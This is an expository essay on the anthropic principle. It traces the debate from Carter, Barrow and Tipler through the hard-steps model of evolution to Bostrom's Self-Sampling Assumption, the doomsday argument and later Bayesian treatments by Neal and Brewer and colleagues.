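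Another interpretation is that observers bring the universe into being, which Wheeler had suggested in the 1970s and called the participatory anthropic principle. In the usual account of quantum mechanics, a particle has no definite position or spin until a measurement gives it one. Wheeler extended this to the whole universe, so that only a universe that produces observers at some stage becomes fully real, though he called the idea "too frail a reed to stand either advocacy or criticism". Hallberg objects that observers evolved through reactions between particular molecules, which must already have been definite enough to react. The philosopher John Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, adds that even if measurement requires a conscious mind, a world without minds would still exist and would only lack certain kinds of change. Barrow and Tipler themselves remarked that a photographic plate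 would do as well as a person in quantum mechanics. If so, the universe could become definite without any life in it.

The remaining interpretation is that our universe could not exist without an ensemble of others. Barrow and Tipler saw support for this in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. The proposal resembles Carter's world ensemble, but as Bostrom points out, anthropic reasoning does not imply that our universe depends on the others for its existence. It also draws on a rival account of quantum mechanics to Wheeler's proposal because, as Earman notes, physicists devised the many-worlds interpretation to remove the special role of measurement on which Wheeler's idea relies.

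Tipler stated the difference between the new weak and strong principles most clearly in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1986. He wrote that only universes that allow us to evolve exist if the strong principle holds, but that probably all possible universes exist if our existence is merely a selection effect. The book expresses the strong principle mathematically by giving zero weight, in the quantum description of everything, to universes that collapse before life can evolve. In Carter's ensemble, those universes exist without observers.

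Scholars disagree about how far this departs from Carter. Ellis finds Barrow and Tipler's strong principle essentially the same as Carter's. Bostrom agrees that the wording is close but sees no direct connection between the three interpretations and observation selection effects. Lewis and Barnes call Barrow and Tipler's version a new and metaphysical principle that gives the word "must" "full speculative licence".

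Ellis is right about the wording. The 1986 definition is even milder than earlier statements by Tipler, who held that intelligent life must evolve in "any physically realistic universe", and Barrow, who held that the universe "must contain life". But Lewis and Barnes are right about how readers understood it. Hallberg, for instance, credited Carter with the idea that a universe may have to produce life to exist at all. This misunderstanding predates the book. The philosopher George Gale had attributed a similar view to Carter in 1981, and Carter rejected it in 1983, as Earman notes. But the book spread it much more widely under Carter's name.

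### Life that never dies out

Barrow and Tipler arrived at their Final Anthropic Principle by supposing that life had to arise. They wrote that if life then died out before affecting the universe on a large scale, it would be hard to see why it had to arise. This argument is weak because an event can be inevitable without having lasting effects.

Barrow and Tipler's last chapter describes how life might survive. Hallberg counts nine assumptions in it, all of them controversial or uncertain when he wrote. Self-reproducing machines, which Barrow and Tipler regard as alive, spread through the galaxy and eventually the universe. Protons may decay in the far future, so life moves into forms that do not need ordinary matter. The universe then stops expanding and collapses unevenly, and the unevenness supplies more and more energy. Minds use this energy to think faster and faster, so they experience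 endless time even though the collapse takes a finite time. Barrow and Tipler called the end state the Omega Point, a term they took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

The writer Martin Gardner reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in May 1986. He admired its learning and called it "fascinating, exasperating", but proposed renaming the final principle the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP. In his letter replying to the review, Tipler conceded that the final principle was speculative. He argued that it could be tested, because it required the universe to recollapse to a single point and particle masses to follow a certain pattern, but Gardner answered only, "I'm speechless."

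Tipler was right that the final principle has testable consequences, but evidence now counts against the main one, that the universe will recollapse. Since 1998 astronomers have had evidence that the expansion is accelerating, and a universe that keeps accelerating never recollapses. A recollapse is still possible if dark energy changes, as it does in the model by Murai and Takahashi, which has a negative cosmological constant. Even that would give the final principle little support because, as Earman pointed out, evidence that life will never die out would not show that it must never die out. Ellis thinks that the participatory and final principles "somewhat discredited an otherwise very fine volume", and says that both have since faded into obscurity.

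### Human beings and purpose

The word "anthropic", from the Greek for "human being", suggests that the principle is about our species. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould dismissed anthropic arguments as "raw hope gussied up as rationalized reality", in a passage that Hallberg quotes. Bostrom attributes Gould's criticism to the mistaken belief that the principle is meant to put humanity back at the centre of creation, and thinks Barrow and Tipler's reference to carbon encourages this mistake.

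Carter meant observers of any kind. In 1989 he wrote that the principle applied equally to extraterrestrial civilisations and to non-human ones that might arise on Earth. In 2004 he again expressed doubts about the name, but thought it "too late to change". The calculations concern stars, atoms and planets. Earman observes that Dicke's argument would work just as well if it referred only to planets with carbon chemistry, whether or not anything lived on them.

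A related misreading is that the universe exists for the sake of life. Bettini attributes its popularity largely to the debate that followed Barrow and Tipler's book, but he also lists several earlier examples. Wheeler asked in a 1979 interview what good a universe would be "without somebody around to look at it". The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in his autobiography, published the same year, that the universe in some sense "must have known that we were coming". Bettini adds that Barrow and Tipler argued for order in nature more than for a goal, although reviewers stressed the goal. The reviews in *Nature* and *Science* were titled "A place for teleology?" and "Teleological cosmology" (teleology is explanation by purpose).

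Carter calls the idea that the universe was designed for our kind of life a "finality principle" and says it contradicts what he intended. Bostrom argues that anthropic reasoning weakens the case for design because it offers another explanation of fine-tuning. This holds only if there is an ensemble of universes for observers to be selected from; otherwise, the principle is neutral about purpose.

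### The charge of tautology

Gardner considered the weak principle trivial. In his review he compared it to deducing the positions of his ears and nose from the fact that he wears spectacles. Tipler replied with an inequality, derived by Carter, that relates how long the Earth will remain habitable to the number of very improbable steps in the evolution of intelligence. In his foreword to the book, Wheeler gives the example of seven such steps, which would leave less than an eighth of the 4.6 billion years that evolution has taken, or under 600 million years. This conclusion is not trivial, but it depends on the premise that evolution needed improbable steps, which does not follow from the weak principle.

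The philosopher John Leslie gave a more general answer in *Universes* (1989). As Bostrom explains, Leslie accepted that the anthropic principle is a tautology and restated it as the claim that intelligent beings can find themselves only where intelligent life is possible. The weak version applies this to places and times within a universe, and the strong version to whole universes. A universe here is a huge region of space and time that is more or less cut off from others, a boundary that is not sharp, so the line between weak and strong is not sharp either. On this account it matters little that Barrow and Tipler moved the constants from one principle to the other. Their reinterpretation of "must" matters much more, because Leslie's strong version does not imply that any universe has to permit life.

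Leslie illustrated how a tautology can contribute to an explanation. Three fours make twelve, which helps explain why it is dangerous to enter a wood after three groups of four lions have gone in and only eleven have come out. The arithmetic has no factual content, so the explanation also needs the count of lions. In Dicke's argument, the corresponding facts are the lifetimes of stars and our dependence on them. The strong version would need the fact that many universes exist. Bostrom notes that Leslie's strong version would still be true if ours were the only universe, but it could not then explain fine-tuning.

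### The charge that it is unscientific

The physicist Heinz Pagels went further than Gardner. In a 1985 article, "A Cozy Cosmology", he called the anthropic principle an unscientific idea with no place in physics, and asked how "such a sterile idea" could "reproduce itself so prolifically". One of his examples was Collins and Hawking's claim that the universe looks the same in all directions because we are here. Pagels thought this explained nothing, whereas inflation offered a mechanism. According to Gardner, Barrow and Tipler agreed with Pagels about this case.

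Earman rejected both Pagels's verdict and the enthusiasm of the principle's defenders. He argued that the weak principle is just a special case of the ordinary rules for weighing evidence. Let C be Dirac's coincidence, L the existence of life like ours, and T a theory of the universe. Then

P(C and L | T) = P(C | L, T) × P(L | T).

The probability of the coincidence, given that life exists, is close to one under Dirac's theory. Dicke's argument implies that it is also close to one if gravity is constant, so the coincidence favours neither theory unless one of them makes life more likely.

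Earman thought that anthropic arguments often neglect the last factor, P(L | T). Barrow and Tipler had claimed that the weak principle could have counted against the steady state theory before observation refuted it. In a universe without a beginning, there is no reason for a star's lifetime to be close to the expansion timescale, so C would be a surprise. But a steady state universe may well contain more places suitable for life, and the higher value of P(L | T) could make up for the lower value of P(C | L, T). Tipler had tried to use this abundance of life against the theory by arguing that in such a universe we would be overrun by aliens.

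The geologist Thomas Chamberlin had inferred from the great age of the Earth that the Sun must draw on energy stored inside atoms, since it would otherwise have burned out long ago. Barrow and Tipler counted this as the first successful anthropic prediction, but Gardner asked whether Chamberlin had done anything except reason in the ordinary way. If Earman's account is right, Chamberlin had only reasoned in the ordinary way, which is no criticism of his inference. Earman thought the real content of such arguments was the physics needed to show that an observation was to be expected. He suspected that the ingenuity of this physics had misled some very able cosmologists into believing that a profound principle must lie behind it.

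## Observation selection theory from Carter to Bostrom

Earman's view that anthropic reasoning is a special case of weighing evidence was close to Carter's own. In his 1983 paper, Carter restated the weak principle as a rule about probabilities and used it to make a prediction about life elsewhere. Bostrom later tried to fill a gap in this rule.

### Carter's formula and the mousetrap

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change our confidence in competing theories. For theories A and B and evidence E,

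P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The last ratio is the odds on A before considering the evidence E. If E is ten times as probable on A as on B, the odds on A rise tenfold, and if E is equally probable on both, they don't change.

Carter pointed out that the probability of E has to allow for how we came to observe it. He wrote p₀(X) for the probability of a result X that one would derive from theory alone, and pₛ(X) for its probability once someone is actually in a position to make an observation. The two are related by

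pₛ(X) = p₀(X | S),

where S stands for all the conditions that making the observation imposes. Scientists already include the limits of their instruments in S. Carter's addition was that S must also include the conditions for our own existence.

His non-anthropic example concerns a barn that is losing wheat. According to theory A, mice cause much of the loss, and according to theory B, rats cause nearly all of it. An investigator sets a trap and catches a mouse. Suppose mice make up 90 per cent of the animals in the barn on theory A and 10 per cent on theory B. The catch then seems to favour A by nine to one. But if the trap is too small for rats, the first catch is almost certain to be a mouse on either theory, so it is no evidence for one over the other.

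The existence of life on Earth does not show that life is common on suitable planets. The first planet we examined was our own, which was bound to have life however rare life is. In 1981 the biologist Francis Crick described the error of inferring that life is common from this one case, and suggested calling it "the statistical fallacy". Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would be evidence that life is common.

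### The timing of evolution

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Carter found this rough agreement more significant than Dirac's coincidence. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, while the lifetime of the Sun depends on the weakness of gravity, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to be similar.

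Carter asked how long intelligent observers would take to evolve, on average, if their star never burned out. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves orbiting a young Sun. If it were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the match would be a coincidence, since the two processes are unrelated. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would probably need a large part of the time available, as the Earth did. Carter concluded that the average is much longer and that civilisations like ours are very rare.

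He then estimated how many improbable steps evolution had needed. Suppose there were n of them, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the available time, τ. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then nearly proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time,

P(all complete by t) = (t/τ)ⁿ.

The average completion time is nτ/(n + 1), which leaves τ/(n + 1). A single step has the same chance of happening in every year, so if it happens during the period, it comes halfway through on average. Similarly, n random moments divide the period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time left over.

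If the average is set equal to the time evolution took, n can be estimated as the time taken divided by the time left. Carter's figures give 4/6, or about 0.7, and the nearest possible value is one step. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gets the same answer using a slightly greater age for the Earth. Carter thought either one or two steps would fit, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and the last major advance in the brain as candidates.

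This surprised him, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of necessary advances, such as the placenta. His best guess was that most of them were not necessary, and that civilisation could just as well have arisen among egg-laying animals. He also considered whether the Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, which would allow more steps, but he considered this assumption ad hoc.

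Later research supports the assumption. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) cite models in which heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide kills off land plants between 1.0 and 1.9 billion years from now. Dividing 4.5 billion years by these figures gives 2.4 to 4.5 steps. Watson's example, a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, gives about four.

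These estimates are loose because they depend on a single planet. If we arrived four-fifths of the way through the habitable period, our arrival at that point is only about twice as likely with four steps as with one, and about a third more likely with ten steps than with one. The timing also tells us little about how rare observers are. If a single step took three times the available period on average, more than a quarter of suitable planets would still complete it in time. For one step to make us unique in the galaxy, it would have to take billions of times the Sun's lifetime on average. Carter thought this quite possible, since nobody could calculate the rates.

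Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter had found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why observers should arrive late if they evolve easily. Mills and colleagues answer that the Earth could not have supported them much earlier. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed.

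They also question the usual evidence for hard steps, which is that certain innovations happened only once. Other instances may have died out without trace, or the first organisms to succeed may have left no room for competitors. For example, biologists widely treated the origin of photosynthetic structures in plant cells as unique until they recognised that an amoeba had independently acquired similar structures about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have learned of them.

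Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. Their account explains why people could not have appeared much earlier, but not why oxygen took billions of years to build up rather than millions or trillions. Watson suggests that the cause was itself a hard step, because the oxygen came from a form of photosynthesis that evolved only once. He accepts that the planet responded slowly to such innovations. Allowing 1.5 billion years for these delays reduces his estimate from four hard steps to between two and three, including the origin of humans.

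Observing planets around other stars could help decide between these accounts. If this form of photosynthesis was a hard step, Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find no living planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop such an atmosphere, given enough time. Because oxygen can also build up without life, Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it.

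### Freak observers and the Self-Sampling Assumption

Carter's formula excludes places and times at which we could not exist, but it does not specify how to distribute probability among the rest. Bostrom thought this gap made the existing principles too weak for modern cosmology, in which the universe may well be infinite.

Bostrom's argument in *Anthropic Principles* begins with black holes, which slowly evaporate by emitting particles at random. There is a minute chance that the particles will form any given object. Stephen Hawking and Werner Israel had remarked that a black hole could emit "a television set or Charles Darwin". It could also emit a human brain in the state of having just read a thermometer. In an infinite universe with infinitely many black holes, this happens somewhere for every possible reading. Bostrom called these brains freak observers. In *Self-Locating Belief in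 Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) asked what could count as evidence against a theory of such a universe if someone, somewhere, makes every possible observation.

Two theories could both imply an infinite universe but differ on the current temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang, with one predicting 2.7 K (degrees above absolute zero) and the other 3.1 K. Astronomers measure 2.7 K. But both theories make it practically certain that someone measures 2.7 K, because some freak observers will do so even in a 3.1 K universe. The ratio of probabilities in Bayes' rule is therefore one, and the measurement favours neither theory. The same reasoning would make every other scientific observation useless, which Bostrom considered absurd.

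Carter's two principles do not solve this problem. Freak observers can appear even in regions or universes where ordinary life is impossible, so strictly speaking, we could have observed a place unsuited to life. The solution depends on such observers being rare compared with ordinary ones. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had come close to this idea in 1993 by treating each person's location as a random pick from the locations of all intelligent observers. Bostrom objected that no random selection had actually taken place, and proposed a rule about reasoning instead.

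Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is that one should reason as if one were a random member of a set of observers, called one's reference class. Under SSA, the evidence about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background is that I measured 2.7 K, not merely that someone did. If the temperature really is 2.7 K, nearly all observers who measure it get that result. If it is 3.1 K, perhaps one in a million gets 2.7 K, either by mistake or as a freak observer. The measurement therefore favours the 2.7 K theory by about a million to one.

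The self-sampling assumption (SSA) includes both of Carter's principles as special cases. A randomly sampled observer cannot come from a region without observers, which gives the weak principle, or from a universe without observers, which gives the strong principle as a statement about what to expect in an ensemble. The SSA goes further because it also applies where observers are present but uncommon. Bostrom presented it as a first approximation, to be replaced later by a rule that uses more information about one's own position.

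The repair works only if ordinary observers outnumber freak ones. Physicists now usually discuss the opposite case in terms of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance for a moment and have false memories. If a theory implies that most observers with our experiences are Boltzmann brains, then we probably are too, and our evidence for the theory is worthless. *Realism about the external world* (2026) cites the physicist Sean Carroll's term for this, "cognitive instability". It also describes a view that avoids the question of which kind of observer we are. On this view, a person is a state of information that exists in both ordinary and chance-formed brains, and the question is what that person will learn next.

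The measure problem arises again if there are infinitely many observers of each kind. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017) extends Bayesian reasoning to infinite populations in a way that makes sense of how cosmologists handle such cases, but the results still depend on how one weights the observers.

By 2004, Carter's statement of the anthropic principle closely resembled the SSA. He wrote that the prior probability of our own situation should be uniform "over all observers sufficiently comparable with ourselves". He contrasted this with a "ubiquity principle", which spreads the probability evenly over all of space and time, whether or not anyone could live there, and with the autocentric principle, which places all of it on our actual position.

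Carter's new wording filled the gap in his 1983 formula, but applying it required deciding who is "sufficiently comparable". He included extraterrestrials of similar intelligence and said that restricting the principle to humans would make it useless for cosmology. He asked, but did not settle, whether some individuals should have more weight than others, such as Dirac or Dicke compared with a child who dies before learning to count.

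### The reference class and the doomsday argument

The choice of reference class can decide what the SSA implies. The statistician Radford Neal points out that the class must not be too narrow. If it contains only people with exactly your memories, they have all made the same measurements as you, including any misleading ones, and the problem of freak observers returns. Neal argues in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that there is no principled way to decide how much wider the class should be.

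The choice matters most in the doomsday argument, which John Leslie developed and attributed to Carter. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in total or, if we settle the galaxy, 200 trillion. If you are a random sample from all humans who ever live, the chance of having your birth rank is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second. Your birth rank therefore favours the shorter future by 1,000 to one. Even if you previously thought the longer future 99 times as likely, you should now think the shorter one about ten times as likely.

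If the reference class also includes 10¹⁶ extraterrestrials, whose number does not depend on how long humanity lasts, the chance of being the 60 billionth human is about one in 10¹⁶ in either case, and the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 1.02. Neal notes that the effect returns in another form if we are unsure how long intelligent species usually survive, because our early birth rank is then evidence that most of them die out early.

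Carter accepts the doomsday argument. In 2004 he called it a "rather obvious conclusion" that we are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in the history of our civilisation. He inferred that human numbers will either collapse fairly soon, probably through a man-made disaster, or decline gradually. Freeman Dyson had rejected the argument, and Carter accused him of wishful thinking and of relying on the autocentric principle, which takes one's own birth rank as given, so that it cannot be evidence. Carter added that environmental and economic considerations support the same conclusion. These may be good reasons for concern, but they do not show that the anthropic reasoning is valid.

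Neal considers the doomsday argument absurd and offers a parallel. In it, you live in a Himalayan village of 100 people, which visitors tell you is the highest in the world. You think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. If you are a random sample of humanity, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the highest 100 people if the population is only a few million. By the same logic as the doomsday argument, you should therefore be almost sure that the population is only a few million, simply because you live at a high altitude.

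Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, on which reasonable people can differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class does not. He argues that a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts, which should not affect our estimate of when humanity will die out.

### One's own existence as evidence

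One way to avoid the doomsday argument is to add the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers. If one theory implies a thousand times as many observers as another, the SIA makes it a thousand times more probable before birth rank is considered. This exactly cancels the factor of 1,000 by which birth rank favors the theory with fewer observers. The choice of reference class also no longer matters, as long as the class includes everyone who might have had your evidence.

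Neal argues that the Sleeping Beauty problem supports the SIA. In the problem, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she does not remember any earlier awakening. If the experiment is repeated many times, a third of her awakenings follow heads. Neal concludes that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third. The SSA and SIA together imply this answer, while the SSA alone, as usually applied, gives one half.

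Bostrom rejects the SIA because of a case he calls the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, the first implying that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species and the second implying ten. A philosopher who accepts the SIA would be a trillion times more confident in the first theory without any experiment. If an experiment then favoured the second, the philosopher would sooner believe that the experimenters had made a mistake, since the chance of a mistake is much greater than one in a trillion.

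Neal proposes to do without both assumptions. He takes account of everything you know, including all your memories, but treats the evidence only as the fact that someone with those memories exists. Your memories are so detailed that each potential observer has only a tiny chance, ε, of having them. Among N such observers, the chance that at least one does is about Nε. This gives the same results as the SSA and SIA together, without a reference class. The doomsday argument fails because your memories include your birth rank, and the chance that someone has that rank and your other memories does not depend on how many people are born afterwards.

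Neal's rule also deals with misleading observations, provided that the universe is not too large. Someone with all your memories, including a reading of 2.7 K, is much more likely to exist if 2.7 K is the usual result. This no longer holds if the universe is so large that someone with your exact memories is bound to exist under either theory. Neal estimates that it would have to be about 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the part we can see. His rule therefore does not solve Bostrom's problem, which arises in an infinite universe. Neal recommends caution about reasoning from such an extreme assumption, which would also undermine ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics.

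His rule also leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but Neal thinks this is reasonable when two theories disagree only about how densely observers populate a universe of a given size. He illustrates this with a 1983 theory that planets like the Earth form only in a narrow ring around the centre of the galaxy. Suppose the ring contains a tenth of the places where planets would otherwise form. The SIA reduces the odds on this theory tenfold, because the theory implies a tenth as many observers. The discovery that the Sun lies in the ring then raises the odds tenfold, back to where they started. This result makes sense if both theories imply the same number of observers inside the ring, since someone with our evidence is then equally likely to exist on either theory. When the theories disagree about the size of the universe, Neal thinks the thought experiment supports no clear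 conclusion.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, agree with Neal that one should use all one's evidence, but they restore the idea of sampling. They multiply the chance that someone with your memories exists by the chance that you would be that person. If there are M observers, each with a small chance ε of having your memories, this is Mε × 1/M, which equals ε for any M of at least one. Your existence therefore shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain somebody. This supports Carter's 1983 claim that life on Earth is little evidence of how common life is. Under Neal's rule, with a prior that gives every power of ten equal probability, your existence alone would make you 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

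The drawback of this method is that it brings back the doomsday argument. Because your memories include your birth rank, the chance that someone has them no longer grows with the number of humans, but the sampling factor still shrinks as that number grows. Brewer and colleagues accept this result. They answer cases like the Himalayan village by pointing out that any statistical method will mislead the few people who receive unusual data, though anthropic problems are peculiar in that those people really exist.

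Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. Suppose a woman born in Wales wants to estimate the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population. She can treat herself as a random Briton or as a random human being. The Welsh share of humanity is the British share of humanity multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom, so her evidence bears on the Welsh share of the United Kingdom in the same way in both cases.

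This is convincing for proportions, but the doomsday argument concerns a total. Adding extraterrestrials to the reference class leaves the argument intact if we assume that humans make up a fixed share of all observers, but nearly eliminates it if we assume a fixed number of extraterrestrials. The arbitrary choice has become a choice of prior, as Bostrom suggested. That prior is at least a belief about how many other observers there are, so it meets Neal's demand that only beliefs about the world should affect the answer.
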